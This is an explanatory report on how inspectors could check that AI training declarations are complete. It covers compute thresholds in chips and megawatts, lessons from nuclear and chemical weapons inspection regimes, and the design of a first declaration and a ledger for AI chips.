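# Inspector access to undeclared facilities and chips for verifying AI training declarations

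## What would make an AI training declaration complete?

An AI training declaration is a company's or government's list of the computing equipment it holds for artificial intelligence (AI) and the large projects it runs on that equipment. Researchers have proposed such declarations as the basis for an international agreement to limit or report the largest AI projects, much as nuclear inspections are based on declarations of nuclear material. Inspectors would check that the entries are true and find out whether anything is missing. The second task is harder because they have no address to visit for a missing entry. No binding international agreement of this kind is in force. Even the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which deals with human rights and not training runs, still lacked four of its five required ratifications in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani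 már nehezebb* (2026).

### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. A program shows the model a batch of text or other data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch, often for months. The computation consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a run is the total number of FLOP it takes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP, a one with 25 zeros. The most capable models tend to come from the largest runs, so proposals for agreements often set their limits in FLOP. The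 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, calls this measure a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do in the *Summary* of its work on verification.

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of these operations at once. Analysts usually count mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100 chip made by the American company NVIDIA. Operators typically mount eight H100s in a server, stack servers in racks and wire the racks together into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one model. A data center is the facility that houses the cluster and provides its power, cooling and network lines. One data center can hold several clusters, so an inspector who has the building's address but no list of its contents could miss some of them.

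Most chips that run a finished model for its users can also train a new one. An inspector who finds 10,000 chips in a hall therefore still has to find out whether their owner is using them for training.

### What a declaration would list

The fullest scheme so far is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from researchers at the RAND research institute and elsewhere. Organizations would declare what large clusters they own and what they use them for. The declaration of use would cover model weights, training data, training code, records of how busy the hardware was and some intermediate results of the computation.

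No company would willingly hand all that to a foreign inspector, so under the scheme the sensitive part would pass through technology that lets the inspecting side run an agreed test and see little more than the result. Much of that technology still needs to be built or rigorously tested. A list of clusters and their owners is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues concede that an adversary could use it to pick military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

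A declaration can cover planned training runs as well as past ones. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which each would announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. A run above that threshold would be a violation unless its owner had declared it and submitted it to monitoring. The agreement would give each government warning of what the other was about to build, without capping either side's training.

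A declaration can only be complete relative to what the agreement covers, so the agreement has to define its scope. Baker and colleagues limit their agreement to "large-scale" computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Under that definition, a country's declaration could omit a university's 60 chips and still be complete.

### Correctness and completeness

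The terms "correct" and "complete" come from nuclear inspection. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it omits nothing that the agreement covers. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA (2013) says it has the right and the obligation to verify both correctness and completeness in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a treaty that puts all of a country's nuclear material under inspection.

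The IAEA's yearly findings show that inspectors can verify what a state has declared without being able to conclude that the declaration is complete. For 2024, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International counts 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the *declared* material, because it had not finished evaluating whether undeclared material existed. It was not accusing those states of hiding material.

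Sampling explains much of the difference between checking correctness and checking completeness. To test correctness, an inspector can pick forty servers at random from the list and check whether they are there. If all forty are, the inspector can estimate how many false entries the rest of the list might plausibly contain. The inspector can't sample omissions from the list, because they aren't on it. Evidence about completeness has to come from a source the declaring party doesn't control, or at least doesn't control alone, such as a manufacturer's sales records, a power meter, a satellite image or a whistleblower.

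Not every rule needs this kind of evidence. If a company claims that it ran a certain model for its customers, inspectors need only check that claim. A cap on how many chips a state may own requires a complete list of hardware, but Baker and colleagues note that nobody would then have to examine what the chips do. A promise not to do something, such as carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, requires the most evidence. It covers all the hardware a state has, whether or not it is on the list, so a prohibited run on a single hidden cluster would break it.

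### Three kinds of omission

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's concepts of correctness and completeness and divided them into subgoals that together logically imply compliance. Correctness became Subgoal 1.A, that declared uses took place as described. Subgoal 1.B is that truthfully declared uses also obey the rules, since a party can truthfully declare a violation and hope that nobody notices. Completeness became Subgoal 2, that no undeclared large-scale uses exist, which has three cases.

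Suppose a company has declared one data center with 100,000 H100s, all of them running a chatbot for users. The company wants to train a secret model using 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 32,500 of those chips for 90 days.

The company could take the chips for the secret run from the chatbot. This is an undeclared use of known chips (Subgoal 2.A). Inspectors who count the hardware will find every chip in its place, because the declaration omits only how some of them were used. The secret run uses close to 3 million of the 9 million chip-days that the data center has available in those 90 days, and the company must account for that time. It can report the chips as idle or invent innocent work for them. Both are false entries, so this omission will usually come with a failure of correctness, which workload verification (checks that known chips are running what their operator declared)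 could detect.

The company might instead buy another 32,500 chips, keep them in a second hall on the same campus, and leave them out of its declaration. These would be undeclared chips at a known site (Subgoal 2.B.1). Even a perfect check on the declared chips' workload would find nothing wrong, because those chips really are serving the chatbot. The inspectors know the address, but they need to see the rooms that the declaration omits or get a figure for the whole campus, such as its power draw, to compare with the listed equipment.

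The chips could also go to an undeclared site that the inspectors don't know about (Subgoal 2.B.2), where a right to enter every declared building is of no direct help. They may also be spread across several places. Baker and colleagues treat chips in many locations as one cluster if a single party controls them, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Seven such groups would be enough for the secret model. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a regime should put more weight on tracking chips through their narrow supply chain than on searching for secret buildings.

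Wasil and colleagues use a coarser division into unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers, which is adequate for sorting detection methods. The finer division is more useful for judging access rights, because inspectors need a different right for each kind of omission: to examine the work of a listed chip, to walk through an unlisted room, or to go to an unlisted place.

A violator needs only one of the three to work. Baker and colleagues infer that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point, since a rational violator will look for it. If inspectors would detect an undeclared use nine times in ten but a hidden site only two times in ten, the regime's overall chance of detection is roughly two in ten, and spending more on workload checks will not raise it.

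The rule fails if a violator spreads the cheating around. Ten thousand known chips on a false workload, another ten thousand in the second hall and 12,500 in a rented warehouse would together complete the run, though each group would be well below the size that would raise an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer that sets the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold of the goal above it. For the secret model, inspectors would then have to rule out undeclared use of about 16,000 known chips, the presence of about 8,000 undeclared chips at known sites, and another 8,000 elsewhere. The buffer closes the gap but requires inspectors to look for smaller violations.

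### From a training threshold to chips and megawatts

How small those things are depends on the threshold in the agreement. The calculation has two steps:

chips = size of the run ÷ (operations per second × utilization × seconds)

power = chips × power per chip

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format that developers use for training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a set pattern. For ordinary work, the rate is half that, about 989 trillion, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. Real clusters fall short of this peak because chips wait for data and for one another, so this estimate assumes 40% utilization. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, gives 30–40% as typical for clusters that several clients share. At 40%, one H100 delivers about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7.8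 million seconds), so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time needs about 32,500 of them. At 30%, it would need about 43,000.

An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts (kW) of power, including its share of the rest of the server and cooling. *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.82 for the other computing equipment, then by a factor for cooling and losses that averaged 1.14 in specialized AI facilities in 2023. This gives 1.45 kW for the 700-watt H100. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found that an eight-chip H100 server drew at most 8.4 kW in training, compared with the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. With the same allowance for cooling and losses, that is about 1.2 kW per chip. A separate Epoch AI breakdown, for data centers with newer NVIDIA systems at peak load, multiplies chip power by 2.44, which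 would give 1.7 kW for an H100. The 10^26 run therefore needs about 45 megawatts (MW), with a reasonable range of 39 to 55 MW.

Newer chips reduce the size of the undeclared facility that inspectors would need to find. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip, now on sale, at 4,000 trillion operations a second in the same 16-bit format, without sparsity. It fits 40,000 of them into a 100 MW facility, or 2.5 kW per chip including the rest of the facility's power use. In an 8-bit format, which is faster but less precise, the rating rises to 17,500 trillion. The table uses the same 90 days and 40% utilization, although 40% may be too high for the 8-bit case because a faster chip waits more often for data.

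| Size of run | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 chips, 0.45 MW | 80 chips, 0.2 MW | 18 chips, 0.05 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 chips, 4.5 MW | 800 chips, 2 MW | 184 chips, 0.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 chips, 45 MW | 8,000 chips, 20 MW | 1,840 chips, 4.6 MW |

The chips and power needed rise in proportion to the threshold, so if negotiators lower it a hundredfold, inspectors have to find sites a hundred times smaller. A hidden 45 MW site would be a substantial industrial installation. For comparison, Epoch AI gives 13 MW for the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity in January 2019 and 280 MW for xAI's later Colossus. At 10^24 FLOP, a violator needs about 41 H100-generation servers, or 80 Rubin chips, which NVIDIA sells in racks of 72. A declaration complete down to 10^24 FLOP therefore amounts to a claim that nobody in the country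 has an undeclared rack or two running for three months.

The lower threshold also falls outside what Baker and colleagues set out to verify. Their methods address thousands of chips, but even the 10^26 run would need fewer than 2,000 Rubin chips in 8-bit. Baker and colleagues also caution that verification by sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They expect the trend to continue as chips and algorithms improve, and doubt that any regime could keep a fixed amount of computation out of reach indefinitely.

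The columns also show that a chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on the number format. One Rubin equals about four H100s in 16-bit work and nearly nine in 8-bit. Unless the agreement specifies the format, two states could report the same stock of chips in good faith and give totals that differ by a factor of two.

A violator can also use fewer chips by training more slowly. If the secret run takes a year instead of 90 days, 10^26 FLOP requires only 8,000 H100s and 11 MW, or about 450 Rubin chips running in 8-bit on little more than 1 MW. A slow run has drawbacks, because the hardware is exposed to discovery for four times as long and the model may be out of date when it is finished. But if an agreement defines a reportable run by its total FLOP and a reportable cluster by its number of chips, a patient developer can exceed the limit for runs on a cluster too small to need declaring.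 The list of sites would then be complete under the agreement's definition and still omit the site of the violation. To prevent this, the drafters would have to set the cluster threshold at the smallest cluster that could exceed the run limit within the longest run they consider plausible.

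## When have inspectors been allowed beyond declared sites, and did it work?

For about twenty years, the main system of international nuclear inspection gave inspectors almost no routine access to places that states had not declared. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. IAEA member states worked out the details in a model agreement, which the agency published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement under the treaty follows it.

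### Declared plants and strategic points

The IAEA's duty to verify completeness as well as correctness comes from the model agreement's opening paragraphs. The later paragraphs on access are much narrower. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to "strategic points", agreed places in a declared plant where they can measure the material. According to an IAEA paper for its General Conference, inspection now covered a state's whole fuel cycle instead of individual facilities, but did so by verifying material at certain strategic points.

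The IAEA paid too little attention to whether declarations were complete, partly because of this text and partly out of habit, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history funded by the US Department of Energy (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). For instance, the agency could return to a working plant to check that its design had not changed, but rarely did.

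Some omissions were legal. The full procedures did not apply to uranium in the early stages of processing, such as the concentrate that mills produce from ore. States reported exports of nuclear material but not of the equipment for processing it. Until 1992, the standard terms required design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so a state could nearly finish a secret enrichment plant without breaking its agreement. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it required operators to declare a data center only when they switched on the chips.

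Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that experts explain this gap in two ways. The negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought most states could not build a self-contained fuel cycle. Baker adds that the experts typically offer little evidence for these explanations. Sovereignty concerns also played a part, because many governments at the time would have rejected short-notice inspections.

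The model allowed inspectors to go beyond the listed locations in one way, through a special inspection, which the IAEA could request if it considered its information inadequate. The state had to consult at once, but the visit required its agreement. If the state refused, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, could declare access "essential and urgent", demand it, and report a continued refusal to the UN Security Council. Officials came to see the procedure as confrontational, to be used only when the Director General had a compelling case. Before 1993, the IAEA had carried out one special inspection, in Romania, where a new government had requested it to clear up its predecessor's activities.

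### What Iraq left out

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the two research reactors and the fuel laboratory it had declared at the Al Tuwaitha research center. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had used other buildings on the same site to separate plutonium, convert uranium and test electromagnetic enrichment, which uses magnets to separate the uranium isotope needed for weapons. Some of those buildings were next to ones the IAEA had been inspecting. An AI company could similarly have an undeclared second hall on a declared campus.

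The larger plants were at undeclared sites around the country. Rosenthal and colleagues list a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira, electromagnetic enrichment plants at Al Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, two centrifuge sites, and a plant for developing and making the weapons, though not all of them were operating yet. Iraq supplied the conversion plant with more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that it had produced at home and did not have to report. It correctly declared the concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal and did not use it, so inspectors who checked those entries would have found them accurate.

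Better information might not have been enough. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war, and several were intercepting parts for Iraq's secret centrifuge program, but none gave the IAEA a location. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about Tarmiya, because a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence. Once the inspectors had both the tips and the right to enter, they progressed quickly. Governments directed the second inspection team to hidden enrichment equipment and the sixth to an archive on the weapon program.

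### North Korea refused and South Africa agreed

North Korea's agreement entered into force in April 1992. In its first declaration, North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation using damaged fuel. The IAEA's analysis of plutonium and swabs from the plant's equipment pointed to several operations. The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant, which looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. The waste would have helped the IAEA work out how much plutonium North Korea had made.

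North Korea refused access, saying the structures were military and had nothing to do with the plant. Director General Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea rejected that too, the Board demanded the inspection within three months, the first time it had used this power. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty. The Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply, but North Korea did not. Talks between the United States and North Korea eventually produced a freeze on the known plants.

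Rosenthal and colleagues count this as a success for the IAEA because it detected and reported the inconsistency, even though governments could not compel North Korea to comply. I mostly agree, but, as they note, all the suspect activity was at or beside declared plants, where inspectors were already present and could take samples. The case shows little about how well the IAEA would have handled a hidden site elsewhere.

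South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 after years of running uninspected enrichment plants, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. The government let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned nuclear facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba site. Their questions about both, and about discrepancies in the inventory, helped lead South Africa to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The IAEA then interviewed former managers and workers. The treaty did not require this much access. The government allowed it because it had given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it had.

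### The Additional Protocol, article by article

After Iraq, the IAEA first used powers it already had, such as demanding design information earlier, and then asked its members for new ones. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which states adopt voluntarily. The IAEA describes the protocol's principal aim as assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

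Article 2 of the Additional Protocol requires states to declare much more than nuclear material, according to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). A state must describe every building on a nuclear site, report its uranium mines, and list its research on the fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved. It must also report factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuges, exports of such equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. A false declaration therefore has to match many more facts that the IAEA can check elsewhere.

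These duties have limits. For private research that the government neither funds nor controls, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information. The equipment lists leave out dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The IAEA had proposed that states report imports as well as exports, and that inspectors verify both. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the final text requires routine reports only of exports and provides no systematic verification.

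Article 4 governs complementary access, the right to visit places beyond the routine inspection points. It forbids the IAEA from verifying the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". On nuclear sites, inspectors may choose places selectively to look for undeclared activity. In most other places, they may request access only to resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it. They must first give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

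The same article requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a description of what the inspectors will do. The notice can be two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for a place on a nuclear site that they are already inspecting. Baker notes that negotiators wanted a minimum partly because the officials who escort inspectors may not themselves have access to a building with no nuclear material in it, and need time to arrange it. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise.

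Article 5 gives inspectors stronger access rights at some locations than at others. The state must open any place on a nuclear site, along with mines and certain stores and closed plants. For equipment factories and research sites elsewhere, it must give access or, if it can't, make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The same rule covers all remaining locations in the country, which the Congressional Research Service (2017) describes as "any location specified by the Agency", but inspectors may go there only to take environmental samples at first. Only if the samples leave the question open may they look around and use radiation detectors or other methods that the state accepts. Early drafts would have allowed sampling nearly anywhere for any purpose, but governments worried about their constitutions and about intrusion.

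An AI agreement could not simply copy that clause, which lets an inspector into an unlisted warehouse primarily to wipe surfaces for nuclear particles and only secondarily to look for machines. For chips, the drafters would need to put the right to look for machines first, or find some trace of computing that inspectors could usefully sample.

Article 7 lets the state ask for managed access, meaning arrangements that protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security, or information that would help others build weapons. The arrangements agreed between the United States and the IAEA include covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers and, in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into a room. Article 9 allows sampling over wide areas, but only after the Board has approved the method, which it had not done by 2002. Articles 11 and 12 require states to issue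 inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that visa delays don't hold up inspections called at 24 hours' notice.

States with nuclear weapons accepted less. The United States accepted all the measures but kept a National Security Exclusion, which lets it withhold, at its sole discretion, access to any activity, location or information of direct national security significance. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the IAEA can inspect undeclared locations only if the US government agrees. China and Russia accepted only measures connected with states without nuclear weapons. All three countries made these concessions without a legal duty to be inspected, and Powell argued that the American offer was critical to getting a strong protocol. But an AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, and neither has accepted the full Additional Protocol.

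### Access rights in six regimes

Other agreements give inspectors different rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would allow inspections at the site of a suspected explosion, but it has not entered into force. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. The 2015 Iran deal restricted Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. UN resolutions governed the inspections in Iraq from 1991. The periods in the table come from the texts of the treaties, the deal and the resolutions.

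| Regime | Who can trigger a visit | Notice | Delay before entry | Area | Grounds for refusal | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | IAEA | 24 hours; 2 hours or less on a nuclear site during an inspection | No fixed limit if the state offers other means | All of a nuclear site; elsewhere any location, initially for sampling | Inability to give access, with every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA otherwise | Regular |
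| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it | 12 hours before arrival in the country | Up to 108 hours after arrival | Any location in a member state | No right to refuse; managed access inside | None |
| Test-ban treaty | Any member state, with 30 of 51 Executive Council votes | 24 hours before arrival in the country | Team arrives within 6 days of the request | Up to 1,000 square kilometers | No right to refuse an approved visit; restricted zones inside | None; not in force |
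| New START | Either party, up to 18 times a year | 32 hours before arrival in the country | Up to 24 hours after inspectors name the site | Declared and formerly declared sites | No duty to open any other site | 328 inspections, none at undeclared sites |
| Iran deal | IAEA; 5 of 8 members of a Joint Commission decide disputes | 24 hours under the Additional Protocol | Up to 24 days in a dispute | Any location of concern | Request aims at military secrets; Iran may offer other means | Protocol visits until 2021; no known use of the 24-day procedure |
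| UN inspections in Iraq | UN inspectors | None | None allowed | Whole country | None | Hundreds of visits, some obstructed |

The notice periods are misleading if read alone because they cover different intervals. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at an airport or border post. The two sides may then argue about the perimeter of the site, and the host has up to 108 hours after the arrival to let the team inside, for a total of up to five days. The Additional Protocol requires 24 hours' notice before the visit itself, so on paper it gives faster access despite the longer notice. In the Iran deal, the 24 days began only with a formal request for access, which followed a request for clarification with no deadline.

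In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither figure came from a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The 1996 test-ban treaty has no quota and puts each inspection to a vote. A request fails if 22 of the 51 Council members oppose it or abstain.

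### Why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the voting rules cannot explain why. The accusing state needs no allies, because the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

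Political risks better explain why no government has used its right to request an inspection. A government has to accuse another by name and say what it suspects, which can reveal how its intelligence services found out. It may face a counter-request aimed at its own chemical industry or military bases. After a request, the accused state has up to five days to move or destroy evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim that it has been cleared. Governments also have quieter options, such as raising a concern in private or asking for clarification through the Executive Council. A first request also looks more serious with each year that the right goes unused.

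Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) suggest another reason in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which is that states have historically not called for challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. This is plausible, but their short article gives no cases or counts to support it, and they describe their work on challenge inspections as ongoing. Patronage also can't be the whole explanation, because states without a powerful patron have never faced a chemical challenge inspection either.

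The right to request an inspection can deter cheating even if no one has used it, because a government planning a secret plant has to consider that someone might. But nobody can measure this effect without requests to study. States hold exercises to practice challenge inspections, which test the procedure with a cooperative host, so we can learn little from them about how a real suspect would behave.

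### Access after a war, and access by agreement

The UN inspectors in Iraq had the strongest rights in the table because Iraq had just lost a war and could not bargain over the terms the way a state joining a treaty can. Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, and economic sanctions were to remain until Iraq had given up its banned weapons. Later resolutions demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle.

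Iraq obstructed the inspectors anyway. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraq held a team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents on the weapon program. The inspectors prevailed both times with the Security Council's support. They uncovered and dismantled most of the nuclear program, but left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

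When inspections resumed in November 2002, the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors visited 411 sites in less than four months. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003, and its own search afterwards found no stockpiles. Governments that already believed Iraq was hiding something still doubted that its declarations were complete, even though the inspectors had the widest access rights any inspectors have held.

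Iran agreed to give inspectors access beyond its declared sites. From January 2016, it provisionally applied the Additional Protocol as part of the nuclear deal, and the deal added a 24-day limit for disputes over undeclared locations. Under the deal's voting rule, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China by five to three. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining four Western members would have needed Russia's or China's vote.

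Baker describes how the IAEA sampled three suspected undeclared sites in Iran, at least some of them on tips from governments, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. This is the best evidence so far that access beyond declared sites can expose an omission. However, although the IAEA had a right to access with 24 hours' notice, getting in took about seven months. It asked for access to two of the sites in January 2020, and Iran let inspectors in that August and September, after the Board had passed a resolution. Movable equipment could be removed during such a delay, even though uranium particles can remain.

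Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and then admitted inspectors only under its basic agreement. In June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. In July, Iran suspended cooperation by law and the remaining inspectors left. A few returned in late August to watch the refueling of the Bushehr power reactor, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards wider inspection. Iran declared that agreement void after UN sanctions returned and the Board passed another critical resolution in November. By then, the IAEA had visited several undamaged plants but none of the bombed enrichment sites. It could not verify what had become of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

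These sites were declared, and the IAEA had measured the material there only days before the attack. Iran's case shows how quickly inspectors can lose even basic access, and with it the baseline for judging whether anything is missing.

### Which systems missed violations

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied how states have designed inspections in general, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many parties used an international body's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. These last two percentages would fit 18 of 38 mechanisms and 3 of 61, which add up to 99, so the contrast is large but rests on small numbers.

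International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means (a state's own satellites and other sensors) came from two-party treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. A multilateral treaty that protected satellite surveillance would therefore be new. The database counts what states wrote into treaties, so we cannot tell from these figures which mechanisms caught violators.

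Baker's 2023 review cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Nonproliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. Under basic safeguards agreements alone, the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. Of the seven, inspectors uncovered only North Korea's violation early. Yet no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under these safeguards. Good checks at declared plants seem to have pushed cheating elsewhere, as one would expect if violators look for the weakest point.

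Baker finds no known major failure of the basic agreement when combined with an Additional Protocol. No state is known to have built secret fuel-cycle plants while under a protocol, apart from Iran's undeclared activities, whose details remain unclear. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may partly reflect which states signed up. States choose whether to adopt a protocol, and one with something to hide can decline or, like Iran, stop applying it.

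Arms treaties between the United States and Russia relied on satellites and spies to find secret sites. Across the three treaties with extensive inspections, Baker counts one allegation of serious secret cheating, a banned Russian missile that the United States denounced 26 years after the relevant treaty took effect. Inspectors had no right to search for it. The test-ban treaty's sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests without on-site inspections.

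Complementary access is the only right under an ordinary multilateral treaty that inspectors have regularly used to go beyond declared sites. The IAEA can invoke it without an accusation from any government, and can cite a reason as minor as an inconsistency between two forms. Challenge inspections allow much broader access on paper, but a government has to be willing to start a diplomatic crisis to request one. This favors giving inspectors under an AI agreement their own right to follow up small discrepancies, even if their right to search is narrower as a result.

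Inspectors would still need to know where to go. Rosenthal and colleagues judge the Additional Protocol "especially strong at facilities and their sites". Inspectors can enter every building there, which largely closes the gap that Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha. Baker concludes that the IAEA depends mainly on voluntary, irregular tips from national intelligence agencies to find separate sites like Tarmiya, and that it has no comparably thorough search process of its own.

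## What should a first declaration of AI chips contain, and how could it be checked?

Inspectors could find hidden chips more easily if they knew how many chips should exist. They could find this out for AI chips, because a small number of factories make them and each chip can carry its own serial number. An agreement could therefore set up a chip ledger that records each covered chip's owner and location from factory to disposal. The ledger would have to start from a first declaration of the chips that already exist.

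### Why the first count matters most

Inspectors would check the ledger with a material balance, an account that compares what should be present with what they count:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips removed

Suppose a country owns 1,000,000 chips when the agreement takes effect but declares only 960,000 (these figures are invented). Over the next year it buys 200,000 chips and scraps 50,000, and reports both truthfully. Inspectors expect to find 1,110,000 chips and count exactly that many, so the account balances. It will balance every later year too, so the 40,000 hidden chips will never appear as a loss. If the country had instead declared everything and diverted 40,000 chips later, the next count would have been 40,000 short.

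An error in the first count of chips can still matter after new chips outnumber the old ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI that would halt progress toward AI far smarter than humans, argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total. This is right for any agreement that bans runs above a fixed size, because 40,000 hidden H100s can complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under 90 days however many other chips the world has. The paper also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so a hidden stock could train better models as it aged. An early error would matter less over time under an agreement that only tries to keep two countries' computing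 capacity roughly equal, because new chips will outnumber the old ones and AI chips probably last only three to six years.

### What the declaration would list

Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to file a register of every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of linked or co-located chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to file anything. The threshold is this low because the draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

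Scher and colleagues expect states to need more than 120 days to find every such cluster. In their timetable, authorities register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those of about 100 by day 100, but reach clusters near the 16-chip limit only in the second year. An honest state would therefore miss the legal deadline. Negotiators could set later deadlines for smaller clusters, but Scher and colleagues warn that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

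To test whether the register is complete, inspectors need entries they can compare with someone else's records. The table lists sources that Scher and colleagues suggest and others that ordinary commerce already produces.

| Item | What the state would list | Independent record that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Type, serial number, owner, location | Sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors |
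| Chips sold | Serial number, buyer, date | The buyer's own declaration; customs records of the importing country |
| Chips scrapped | Serial number, date and method of destruction | Certificates from inspectors who watched; recyclers' and repair firms' records |
| Chips in storage | Serial number, warehouse, date of arrival | Shipping, insurance and warranty records |
| Data centers | Address, floor plan, capacity | Satellite images, building permits, interviews with builders |
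| Large power connections | Every connection above an agreed size, with its user | Grid operators' contracts and meter readings |
| Chip factories | Silicon wafers started and finished, by product | Delivery and service records of the companies that supply the machines |
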